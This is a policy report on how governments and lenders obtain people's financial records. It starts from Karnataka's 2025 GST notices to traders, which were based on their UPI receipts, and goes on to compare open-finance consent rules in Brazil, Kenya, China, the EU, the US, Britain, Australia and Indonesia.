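On 11 July 2025 the Commercial Taxes Department of Karnataka, a state in southern India, said it had sent notices to traders who received more than ₹4 million a year through UPI and had evaded GST. It had obtained data on traders' receipts for April 2021 to March 2025 from UPI service providers, according to A2Z Taxcorp's *Karnataka commercial tax dept targets traders evading GST*.

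Reports differ on how many GST notices went out. The Week's *GST notices based on UPI transaction* (2025) gives nearly 6,000, Deccan Herald's *GST notices sent to 7,000 unregistered vendors across Karnataka* around 7,000, and Taxo's *CM Siddaramaiah to meet with trade bodies, officials to resolve GST mess* (2025) more than 16,000.

A meat seller in Bengaluru received a notice for ₹9.1 million, and a vegetable trader received one for ₹2.9 million, although fresh vegetables carry no GST, as NDTV's *Bengaluru Street Vendors Seek GST Relaxation After Notices Over UPI Turnover* reports. Meera Suresh Pandit, a joint commissioner in the department, told reporters that each notice proposed registration, tax, interest and penalties, and that officers would decide only after considering the trader's reply.

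An officer who knows only a trader's receipts can reach such figures quickly. At the standard GST rate of 18%, the shopkeeper's takings over four years would produce a proposed bill of about ₹3.15 million before interest and penalties, more than twice her profit over the period. If she had registered in time, she could have joined a scheme that charges 1% to businesses with turnover below ₹15 million, according to Taxo's *Using UPI data, government cracks down on un-registered traders* (2025). She would then have paid about ₹44,000 a year.

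Some vendors stopped accepting UPI, even though they lost customers as a result. Traders' associations called for a boycott of UPI and a strike on 25 July, and one organiser told South First (*GST ‘bhagya’ thanks to UPI*) that traders would also stop selling dairy products the day before.

The state government could not cancel the notices on its own, because the central and state governments run GST jointly. Officials said small traders could get relief only if both governments agreed, according to Taxo's *State and Centre have to agree on reprieve for small traders* (2025). The deputy chief minister, D. K. Shivakumar, promised to ask the central government to withdraw the notices, and blamed the BJP, the party in power nationally. Chief Minister Siddaramaiah offered a compromise in which the department would withdraw notices to vendors who proved they sold only exempt goods, and waive arrears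 for those who registered and followed the law from then on.

### The tax office's case and the vendors' case

The tax office's strongest argument is that Parliament set the thresholds and officers have to apply them to everyone. Pandit said the department couldn't identify every unregistered trader individually, so it used UPI data to find likely ones. It treated the data as only one indicator. If a trader didn't reply, it would send three reminders and, if necessary, visit.

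Tax evasion also hurts honest competitors. A registered shop with the same sales and profit margin as the shopkeeper would pay about an eighth of its profit under the 1% scheme, while she paid nothing. Kumar Prasad, a chartered accountant, told Deccan Herald that tax is a chain, and when one trader leaves it, the burden falls on the person just before the break.

Pandit's claim that traders had collected tax from customers and kept it is less convincing, because a vegetable seller who never added GST to her prices had collected none.

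The vendors mostly objected to how the department enforced the law. Sajjanraj Mehta, a trade activist, accepted that it had the legal power to use the data, but said many small traders didn't know that officials would treat their UPI receipts, which often mixed business and personal payments, as undeclared turnover. He also thought the department should have separated exempt goods from taxable ones before writing to anyone. A senior official said the department couldn't tell from the payments what a trader had sold. Vendors therefore had to supply the proof, even though they may not keep books.

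The problem was much worse because the department didn't send notices until 2025 for receipts going back to 2021. If it had written to the shopkeeper after her first year above the threshold, she would have owed tax for one year instead of four, and could have joined the 1% scheme for the rest. Many vendors seem to have wanted something like this. One asked the government to withdraw the demands and give traders time, and said they were willing to register and pay in future.

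### Whether vendors gave up UPI for good

The evidence that traders moved away from UPI comes from what vendors and their representatives told reporters. Mehta saw hesitation in the markets and grocery shops of Bengaluru and Mysuru, but said digital payments remained strong in areas with tech-savvy customers. None of these accounts measures how many traders moved away from UPI or for how long.

UPI's continued growth in the year after the notices doesn't show that the vendors came back. If 16,000 businesses that each took 100 payments a day had all dropped UPI, the monthly total would have fallen by about 50 million payments, or 0.2%.

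Payment firms could settle the question by comparing small merchants' receipts in Karnataka with those in neighbouring states, before and after July 2025. They could also count the merchants who receive just under ₹4 million a year. If that number jumped in Karnataka, some traders were probably keeping their UPI receipts below the threshold by taking cash or using a relative's QR code.

Either habit would damage the records that lenders use. If a trader moves half of her sales into cash, her business looks to a lending model as if it has shrunk by half. In the Indifi study, firms that took more cashless payments had only a small advantage in getting loans. A vendor who fears a bill for several years' profit would probably give up that advantage.

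### Legal powers to obtain records

The Karnataka data came from payment firms, and no lender or account aggregator appears in accounts of the notices. The tax office needed neither, since the GST Act lets a tax commissioner order any person to supply information connected with the tax. Income-tax officers have similar powers. Banks and non-bank lenders must also report suspicious transactions to the government under the money-laundering law.

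An aggregator's list of a person's linked accounts might help an officer decide which banks to approach, though the aggregator couldn't tell the officer what that person earned.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act will do little to limit such requests when its main provisions take effect in May 2027. It lets a company disclose data without consent when another law requires disclosure to the state. Section 17 also removes most of the Act's protections when data is processed to prevent, detect or investigate an offence or any other breach of the law, such as failing to register for GST. The tax office would still have to keep the data secure, but a trader couldn't use the Act to find out what it held about her or to have it corrected.

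The central government can also exempt any state agency it names from the whole Act, on grounds such as national security or public order. The Act doesn't require it to show that the exemption is necessary or proportionate. Even public bodies without such an exemption don't have to erase personal data once they have finished with it.

The Rules made under the Act will also let the central government require any company to hand over personal data for purposes that include carrying out "any function under any law". In security cases, it can stop the company from telling the person whose data it is. Officials could also ask a lender for a copy of the shopkeeper's statement that the lender would have deleted if not for the one-year retention rule.

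Officials learn little new about a borrower's payments from the lender's copy of her records, since her bank holds the original. But the lender may also hold its own interpretation of the payments, including an estimate of her income and labels that separate sales from gifts. A tax officer would find those more useful than a raw statement, and could easily give a mistaken label too much weight.

### Checking on people who receive government help

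The aggregator network also has a template for monitoring people on government schemes. Sahamati's library lists it as active and credits it to a workshop involving the Ministry of Rural Development and NABARD, the state-owned rural development bank. The limits suggest that its designers had job-training programmes in mind. Srikanta, in *Fair Use Explained*, gives the reason for each one:

| Term | Limit | Reason |
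|---|---|---|
| Account | One bank account, chosen by the beneficiary | It receives her salary |
| Detail | Profile, summary and transactions | To confirm who she is and see her salary arrive |
| Fetches | Three a month | To try again if the salary is late |
| Records in each fetch | One month | Salaries arrive monthly |
| Consent validity | 18 months | To check that a trainee stays in work |
| Data life | One day | Checks take place on the day the data arrive |

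These limits are tighter than those for monitoring a loan. Still, the template gives the agency every transaction in the account for that month, even though it needs to know only whether a salary arrived. Over 18 months it could fetch her records 54 times.

The stated purpose also varies. In Srikanta's slides, the beneficiary agrees to checks on her income and whether she has kept her job. In Sahamati's template library, she agrees to help measure "the efficacy and impact of government schemes", which a trainee might reasonably take to mean that officials will study the programme's average results. Srikanta's wording makes clear that they will check on her personally, which could matter if a later payment depends on her staying in work.

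A ministry is not a regulated financial firm, so it would presumably need a bank such as NABARD to collect the data. Srikanta tells members to keep consent voluntary, to offer other ways of sharing data and not to treat such templates as a "surveillance tool". A payslip could be the alternative here, but a trainee who thinks she could lose a place on the scheme by refusing is under much the same pressure to consent as a borrower who needs a loan.

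### Tax and provident-fund records for lenders

If more government records are added to the network as planned, data would mostly flow the other way, from the state to lenders. In August 2026 Sahamati said it expected new data from the Central Board of Direct Taxes, which collects income tax, and the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, which runs retirement savings for formal employees. It gave no date for either.

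A provident-fund record showing that an employer has paid contributions every month is good evidence of a steady job. It would not help a street vendor, who has no employer. An income-tax return would let a lender compare what the shopkeeper declared with what her bank account received. If she earns ₹350,000 and declares ₹200,000, under-declaring saves her little or no tax but may get her a smaller loan. Lending on tax returns therefore gives people a reason to declare more, which the tax office would welcome.

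A tax department that supplied a borrower's returns would also learn from the consent artefact where and when she had applied for credit. Repeated requests under a monitoring consent would suggest that she still had the loan. The GST network already supplies returns, so it can already learn these details. Regulators could require these departments to use this information only to answer the request.

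### Documented uses and feared ones

Critics' broadest fear is that the state will combine records of payments, loans, taxes and benefits into a single profile of each person, though only some of what this would require exists.

| Use by the state | What has happened | Does it need the person's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unregistered traders from UPI receipts | Karnataka did this in 2025 | No |
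| Checking a trainee's salary through an aggregator | Sahamati lists an active template | Yes |
| Demanding records from companies under the data protection Rules | The power begins in May 2027 | No |
| Reading data under a full exemption from the Act | The power to exempt agencies begins in May 2027 | No |
| Searching lenders' files or credit scores for tax evaders | A fear, which the Karnataka case does not bear out | No, if an officer has a legal power to demand them |

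The one documented case, involving vendors, is serious, but it arose from ordinary tax powers and payment data. It would have happened even if lenders had never read bank statements and the aggregator network had not existed. A published yearly count of official demands to banks, payment firms, lenders and aggregators would show whether the other uses were becoming common.

### Indonesia's single payment identifier

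Indonesia's central bank, Bank Indonesia, plans to link each person's financial information through a Payment ID, a nine-character code generated from their national identity number, according to the news agency MINA. Bank Indonesia said the code would support credit analysis alongside the country's existing credit information system, so it would be useful to both lenders and the state.

Biometric Update's *Indonesia's Payment ID delayed as concerns mount* describes a plan to make Payment ID compulsory from 17 August 2025 for transactions above 10 million rupiah (US$617) a day, and later for smaller ones. Each payment would include data on its sender, receiver, amount and purpose. The government hoped to use the system against online gambling, illegal lending and money laundering, and to send social aid to the right people.

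Many Indonesians feared that officials would watch their spending. The country's 2022 data protection law requires a supervisory authority, but none yet existed. Aziz Fajar, a lecturer at Universitas Airlangga, warned that a tool meant to combat illegal lenders could help them find customers if thieves sold stolen spending records to online lending platforms.

The Jakarta Post's *BI cancels Payment ID rollout amid public privacy outcry* (2025) reported that Indonesia's central bank had cancelled the system's August launch. Bank Indonesia said it had never planned a national launch for that date. Dicky Kartikoyono, who headed its payment policy department, said the reports had mistaken a trial of social aid payments in Banyuwangi, a district in East Java, for a national launch. According to VOI's *Payment ID Has Not Been Launched Nationally*, he promised that nobody would use a person's data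 without that person's approval, and expected the full system to take about four years.

Bank Indonesia has kept the plan despite the outcry. Its annual economic report, *Laporan Perekonomian Indonesia 2025*, still describes Payment ID as a unique identifier for everyone who makes payments, which will supply detailed data for policy, business and public services. Another part of the system would screen online retail payments before they settle, so that firms could refuse suspicious ones. In the first quarter of 2026 the bank was working on integrated payment data that would let it record and analyse every transaction in real time, and was planning rules for payment data (Bank Indonesia, 2026).

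Under the Indonesian plan, the central bank would hold linked records before any official asked about a particular person. In India, an official usually has to ask the firm that holds the records. The request takes some effort and leaves a trace, but Karnataka's tax office still obtained four years of traders' receipts.

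## Comparable systems in other countries

Most countries with a scheme for sharing financial records have chosen a model closer to India's than Indonesia's. By 2024, 95 jurisdictions had some policy on sharing financial data with the customer's permission, according to *Opening doors to open finance* (Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. These schemes are usually called open banking if they cover only bank accounts, and open finance if they also cover products such as insurance and investments.

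Eroglu and colleagues describe the early evidence as broadly positive but call for more research on the policies' causal effects. Countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of one rule, but it can rule out some obvious explanations, such as the idea that short consents keep people from using a scheme.

### Brazil: a mandatory scheme without aggregators

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system much like UPI, in November 2020. At least 170 million people have used it, according to slides by the bank's governor, Galipolo (2026). The country's open finance scheme works alongside Pix, so a customer can let another firm read her account and start payments from it.

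Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução Conjunta nº 1, de 4 de maio de 2020* (2020), the scheme's founding rule, has changed several times and now requires the largest banks, and any institution or group with more than five million customers, to share data. Smaller institutions may join only if they supply data as well as receive it. Shared customer records must go back at least 12 months.

In Brazil, no aggregator stands between the lender and the bank. A borrower gives her consent to the lender, and her bank then checks her identity and asks her to confirm what it is about to send. In India, the bank relies on the aggregator's confirmation that she agreed. The Brazilian method gives her a second chance to notice an excessive request, but it adds a step at which she might give up.

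Brazil and India also differ on what a customer's bank may know about a request for her data. Brazil forbids the lender to tell the bank why she is sharing the data, except under partnership contracts. The bank therefore can't tell from the request whether she is looking for a loan elsewhere, but it also can't check the purpose, which the Reserve Bank of India requires Indian banks to do. A Brazilian bank also may not suggest that a customer withdraw her consent unless it has good reason to suspect fraud. This rule stops banks from scaring customers away from competitors, but it also limits the bank's ability to warn her.

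Lenders may not obtain consent through a standard-form contract or a pre-ticked box. The same rule in India would partly address the complaint that customers give a single consent for everything, though a lender could still refuse anyone who declined to share data.

### How long a Brazilian consent lasts, and how many people have given one

Brazil limited each consent to 12 months until October 2023, when the central bank removed the limit, according to *Annual consent renewal Open Banking BACEN*, a guide by the software company VisioAI. A consent may now last as long as its purpose requires. To change the purpose, the period or the data, a lender must tell the customer exactly what will change and get her active agreement, but she doesn't have to log in to her bank again.

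Active consents in Brazil's Open Finance system rose from 92.8 million in July 2025 to 239.8 million a year later, according to *O novo capítulo do Open Finance já começou* (Lopes, 2026). Lopes, who runs the Brazilian company Teros, credits simpler sign-up, the digital transfer of loans between lenders and the arrival of new institutions.

Removing the 12-month limit on consents also inflates this kind of figure. Suppose customers give 10 million new consents a month and never renew or cancel any. The total would stop growing at 120 million with the limit, but without it would reach 240 million after two years and keep rising, even if many customers had forgotten what they approved. The limit ended almost two years before the latest surge began, so its removal can't be the only cause.

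Consents also greatly outnumber people. Lopes counts nearly 126 million "unique" consents and treats them as a measure of how many people and firms take part. But SB24Horas, a Brazilian news site, reported earlier that about 100 million unique consents corresponded to some 30 million people with at least one connected account. If that ratio still holds, 126 million unique consents represent about 38 million people, perhaps a quarter of Brazilian adults. Nandan Nilekani estimates that India's aggregator network reaches about 20% of adults. These rough figures suggest that Brazil's mandatory scheme, which is tied to a hugely popular payment system, has reached a similar share of people to India's voluntary one.

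Brazilian institutions use the connections far more heavily than Indian ones do. Lopes puts traffic at close to 7 billion data calls a week, while India's network carries about 295 million data shares a month. The units differ, since one Indian share may contain what a Brazilian lender collects in several calls, but this probably doesn't explain a roughly hundredfold gap.

### Whether Brazilian borrowers pay less

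The closest evidence on interest rates is about competition from fintechs. *Fintech Competition and Banks' Shrinking Margins in Brazil* (Xu, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that this competition cut banks' average lending rates by 2.7 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. Banks became more efficient but earned less on each loan. Customers began sharing data through open finance only in 2021, when some of Brazil's fintechs were already large, so open finance can explain only part of that fall, and possibly very little.

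Capgemini's *Open Finance Maturity Index in Brazil* (2026), a consultancy report, found that 71% of companies already used open finance data to manage customers, and that they saw gains from it. Customers reported saving time but were still waiting for discounts and lower rates.

Lopes expects the savings to be R$7.5 billion (about US$1.5 billion) a year, assuming that borrowers refinance R$250 billion of loans at rates three percentage points lower. More cautious assumptions give R$2.5 billion, and more optimistic ones give R$20 billion. All three estimates come from multiplying assumed numbers, so they are weak evidence of what lenders will do.

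Since November 2025, borrowers in Brazil have been able to ask a new lender to take over an existing loan, and the new lender uses their shared records to make an offer. The old lender may make a counteroffer, and the borrower can back out until the new lender pays off the debt. Ana Carla Abrão, who heads the scheme's governing association, told SB24Horas that unsecured loans cost 4% to 20% a month. On a debt of R$1,000, that is R$40 to R$200 in interest each month, so borrowers paying the highest rates could save a lot by switching. The service does not help people whom every lender has refused, because they have no loan to move.

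### Data that leave the regulated firms

Brazil has also had to deal with customers' data being passed on after the first transfer. Retailers, accounting platforms and other firms outside the central bank's supervision were obtaining the data through private contracts with institutions in the scheme, a practice Lopes describes as a grey area. From 22 October 2026, customers must give specific consent for each such partner firm, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Tightens Open Finance Rules on 22 Oct* (2026).

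The new rule distinguishes partners, which use the data for their own purposes, from contractors, which only process it on an institution's instructions. Partners need a yearly audit by an auditor registered with the securities regulator. Institutions had until 1 December 2026 to send the central bank a list of their partners. In late October, the bank had not yet specified what information they must report (Shinohara, 2026, *Banco Central ainda vai detalhar nova regra de parcerias do Open Finance*).

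India's rules are stricter on paper because they don't let an unregulated firm become a data user. But the technology service providers that work for Indian lenders may also be unregulated, and one that pooled several lenders' records would act much more like a Brazilian partner than a contractor. India could easily copy the rule requiring a public list of these firms that shows which ones can read customers' records.

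### Kenya: one company holds the best records

Kenya's most detailed payment records belong to Safaricom, the telecoms firm that runs the mobile-money service M-PESA. Safaricom has about 50 million subscribers in a country of 56 million, and its financial products account for about 95% of digital lending. Its records are essential to M-Shwari, an account offering small loans that seemed to help households cope with shocks. Other lenders have no general right to see the records, even if the customer agrees to share them.

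Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, describe how those other lenders manage. Mwesigwa spent nine months in Nairobi in 2025 observing four start-ups that build credit scores, and interviewed 30 people who worked in lending, data and policy. The paper uses invented names for the firms.

At a workshop on open data, the industry's first since 2018, a speaker cited Brazil as a model and asked what Kenya would need to succeed. Participants repeatedly answered that Safaricom's monopoly had to end. Safaricom's representative replied that the company had enabled competition. Banks and phone companies argued that they had paid to gather "their" data and shouldn't have to share it.

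Lenders therefore rebuild the records from text messages, as some Indian loan apps do. Their software turns alerts from M-PESA and the banks into something close to an account statement. A start-up that the researchers call Moonshot had collected more than 500 million data points from users' devices. Another interviewee's team had labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley lender and suggested adding "sports betting" and "food" to its categories. The head of a third firm said its reports could show what a person could afford, whether she gambled and where she ate.

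Supporters of regulated consent warn of this when they say that lenders will get the data anyway. The lenders asked for permission on customers' phones, but nobody outside them limited how many messages they could read or for how long. People with no other record to show lost the most privacy. India's aggregators have not ended message reading either, but they give a lender with no telecoms business of its own another way to see a customer's payments.

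### What Kenyan scores get wrong

Moonshot's first model relied mainly on how much money had passed through an applicant's account in six months. Only about 20% of borrowers repaid. The firm had assumed that people who moved a lot of money would easily repay a loan of 500 shillings (about US$4), but some had loans from five or six lenders and weren't bothered by small penalties. Software that treats high turnover as a sign of safety could lead to the same error with Indian shopkeepers.

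Some signals of fraud also occur in ordinary phone use. Moonshot becomes suspicious if one phone has produced 20 loan applications in ten days under four different numbers. That may well be fraud, but the firm tracks shared devices more generally, and poorer Kenyans often share phones. Phone companies also reissue dormant numbers, so a new owner can be linked to a stranger's bad debt. An engineer at a phone company described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people in turn.

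Kenyan data scientists judge their models by the Gini coefficient, which equals (2 × AUC) − 1. A data scientist at a bank regarded a Gini of 0.3 (an AUC of 0.65) as decent for new applicants and 0.6 (an AUC of 0.80) as good for existing customers. The figure for new applicants is close to what Rishabh found for Indian business owners without a credit history, so the difficulty of scoring unfamiliar applicants doesn't seem peculiar to either country.

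Lenders accept heavy losses on new borrowers. A bank's product lead said that 20–30% of new mass-market borrowers default, and that "good" repeat customers cover the losses. Suppose a lender makes 100 first loans of 500 shillings at a 7.5% fee, and 20 borrowers never repay. It loses 10,000 shillings and earns 3,000 in fees. Even if the other 80 always repay and the lender has no funding costs, it makes no overall profit until their fourth loan. It therefore has a strong reason to keep them borrowing, whether or not they need to.

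The Kenyan government's own scheme, the Hustler Fund, tried to widen access by ignoring some of the records used to score borrowers. It began lending in November 2022, with loans starting at 500 shillings for two weeks. An engineer involved said its designers left out sports betting and account turnover because existing models excluded most people. A civil rights group later put the default rate at 68.3%. But the president had also announced that defaulters would not be listed with credit bureaus, and some borrowers may have seen the money as a political gift. It is therefore unclear how much of the default rate came from scoring people on less data and how much from removing the penalty.

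### China: a public platform for firms' cash flow

In October 2024, China's central bank began a trial of a national platform on which banks share records of money moving through small firms' accounts. A bank considering a loan can consult records held by other banks if the firm authorises it. India's aggregators let lenders do the same for sole proprietors, but at the end of 2024 they did not cover the accounts of partnerships and companies, which left out many of the firms the Chinese platform was built for.

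A public body runs the Chinese platform, whereas India relies on competing private companies that cannot read the data they carry. Having a single public operator spares lenders the separate contracts that slowed India's network and makes it easy for the central bank to set one standard. It also makes it easier for the state to obtain firms' financial records. A firm owner who worries about tax notices like Karnataka's would probably prefer the Indian arrangement.

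Counts of loans made through such a platform would have the same weakness as Sahamati's totals. Better evidence comes from the economist Shumiao Ouyang's study of Alipay, the private payment app. The study used the staggered arrival of Alipay-linked shared bikes in Chinese cities, which led people to start paying by phone for reasons unrelated to credit. People who started paying with the app in person became 56% more likely to get a credit line from it. This supports the claim that payment records help people get credit, but the payment company was itself the lender, so, as in Kenya, the records helped customers mainly with the company that already held them.

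### The European Union: some data are off limits

European law restricts what a lender may consider more than Indian law does. Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Lenders must assess an applicant on her income, spending and other financial circumstances, using information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. They may not use information from social networks or special categories of personal data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

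A bank statement contains plenty of sensitive information. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. Under that interpretation, a lender that receives the shopkeeper's statement should ignore her weekly payments to a clinic. Like Google's ban on collecting call records, this rule protects her regardless of what other applicants choose to share.

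The rule is harder to apply to a model than to a loan officer, because a model may infer illness from taxi fares and pharmacy purchases. The ban also does not stop a lender from asking for the whole statement and drawing conclusions from a refusal. The directive has applied for about two weeks, which is too short to measure its effect on approvals.

When a lender uses automated processing to assess applicants, the directive also gives them the right to ask for a person to intervene, a clear explanation of the assessment, and a review of the decision. The Indian umbrella trader has no comparable right under the Reserve Bank's guidance on models.

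Two rulings by the Court of Justice strengthen applicants' position under the EU's general data protection law. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the bureau must follow the rules on such decisions even if the lender makes the final choice. In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how much the result would have changed with different data might be.

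The umbrella trader would then learn that six surplus months would have got him the loan. The court allowed for trade secrets by letting a regulator or judge see the disputed material and weigh the lender's interest against the applicant's. An explanation tailored to one applicant partly answers the worry about gaming, because it reveals much less than the whole formula.

### Europe's data-sharing laws

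Since 2018 the EU has required banks to give licensed firms access to payment accounts when the customer agrees. In June 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation on financial data access that would extend this to savings, loans, investments and some insurance. The Council and Parliament began negotiating a final text in 2025 but had not agreed on one by the end of that year. The proposal would let the institutions that hold the data charge for access, and would have the EU's banking regulator write guidelines on which data firms may use for credit scores. India's Fair Use templates serve a similar purpose, but an industry body writes them.

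Nam studied the German lender Auxmoney, where applicants can choose whether to share their bank data. Nam found that applicants with lower credit scores were more likely to share, and that those who shared were less likely to default later. These findings can be reconciled with the theory that the safest people share first if a low score gives applicants a reason to look for better evidence, and those who know their accounts look healthy offer it. In that case, bank data help people whom the credit bureau has underrated, as supporters of inclusion hope they will in India.

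### The United States: a strict rule that never took hold

American firms built their own data-sharing arrangements before any regulator required them, partly by logging in with customers' passwords. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have given customers a right to share their data and placed tight limits on recipients.

A firm could collect, use and keep only the data it reasonably needed to provide the product the customer had asked for. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of data did not count as part of that product. The firm could use the data to improve the product, so a lender would have had a clearer basis for training its models than India's templates provide. Each authorisation lasted a year at most. If the customer did not renew it, the firm had to stop collecting data and, in general, stop using and keeping the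 data it already had.

Under this rule, a lender with five-year consent to monitor a borrower would have had to ask her again four times. It could not have used her rising income to sell her a bigger credit line unless she had asked for one.

A bank in Kentucky and two banking associations sued on the day the bureau issued the rule. Under new leadership the bureau first sided with them, then reopened the rule in 2025 to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal court barred the bureau from enforcing the rule during the rewrite. No bank had yet reached its compliance date, so the rule produced no evidence about how many customers would have renewed.

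One dispute was over the 2024 rule's ban on banks charging for access to customers' data. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, told the companies that collect this data that it would charge them, and it later signed paid agreements with the biggest. These companies' clients include lenders, who will probably pass some of the cost on to borrowers.

### Britain and Australia: short consents and uptake

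Britain ordered its nine largest banks to pay for and build a common technical standard and a central directory of participants. At first, a customer had to log in to her bank every 90 days to keep a service connected, and firms complained that they lost customers who forgot or didn't bother. In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority changed the rule so that every 90 days she only has to confirm to the firm receiving her data that she still wants to share it. The EU kept the login but extended the interval to 180 days.

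Britain had about 15 million users by mid-2025, roughly a fifth of its population if no one is counted twice. The number was already growing quickly under the stricter rule, so the 2022 change can't explain most of the growth.

Australia's Consumer Data Right began sharing bank data in 2020. Consent can last up to 12 months, but only 0.31% of bank customers were sharing data at the end of 2023, according to a review for the Australian Banking Association, which put the industry's costs at A$1.5 billion. Banks had an interest in stressing high costs and low benefits, but the government accepted that the consent process was too cumbersome and simplified it in 2024. Eroglu and colleagues report about 13 data calls per person for Australian banking in December 2025, so existing connections are being used more.

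Uptake seems to have depended more on what customers could do with the connection than on how long it lasted. In Britain, firms could use open banking to take payments as well as read accounts, while Australia's scheme only let firms read them. Brazil linked its scheme to Pix, its instant payment system. Eroglu and colleagues note that read-only schemes may attract only a small group of people who are confident with money. India's aggregators also only read accounts, but borrowers want a loan enough to use them.

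Tania Babina, Greg Buchak and Will Gornall found that open banking in Britain helped consumers get credit and small firms form new relationships with fintech lenders. Their model suggests that open banking can also raise prices for riskier borrowers and for people who value privacy, much as He, Huang and Zhou predicted.

### Consent length, renewal, banned data and fees

| Country | How long a consent lasts | What keeps it going | Use |
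|---|---|---|---|
| India | One month to assess a loan, up to five years to monitor one | Nothing until it expires | 338 million accounts linked (October 2026) |
| Brazil | As long as the purpose requires | Nothing until it expires | About 38 million people, by a rough estimate (July 2026) |
| Britain | No fixed limit | Customer confirms every 90 days | About 15 million users (mid-2025) |
| Australia | Up to 12 months for individuals | A new consent | 0.31% of bank customers (end of 2023) |
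| United States (2024 rule) | Up to one year | A new authorisation | Court barred enforcement |

Britain's scheme grew far faster than Australia's despite asking customers to confirm four times as often, so low uptake abroad doesn't prove that Indian lenders need five-year monitoring consents. Renewal does lose some customers, and lenders would probably lose more than budgeting apps do, because a borrower who consents to get a loan already has most of what she wanted by the first renewal date.

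For the shopkeeper who takes a two-month loan on 1 January 2027, a British-style check would fall due on 1 April, a month after she repays. If she ignored it, the monitoring would stop, even if the lender had wrongly obtained a five-year consent. The check would also end a forgotten consent from an applicant whom the lender had refused. India's aggregators can't detect either case.

Renewing consent works less well while a loan is running, because borrowers in difficulty have good reason to let it lapse and lenders to make renewal a condition of the loan. India could avoid this conflict by requiring renewal only after the due date, when a borrower who has repaid loses nothing by refusing.

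Bans on certain data protect people whom renewal can't help. The European approach seems best suited to facts such as illness. A wider ban could harm applicants more, as Google's ban on collecting call records did in India. Kenya's Hustler Fund suggests that dropping useful signals can be expensive too, though its other weaknesses make it a poor test.

Countries that made banks provide access for free removed an obstacle for new lenders, but left lenders with no financial reason to request less data. Lenders in India have one because they pay a fee per fetch. If a fetch cost ₹5, a hypothetical figure, monitoring a ₹10,000 phone loan five times a month for a year would cost ₹300, or 3% of the loan. Monitoring a ₹500,000 business loan equally often would cost 0.06%. The fee would therefore discourage lenders most from monitoring the smallest borrowers, but would also give them more reason to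 ask those borrowers for a PDF instead, which carries no fee.
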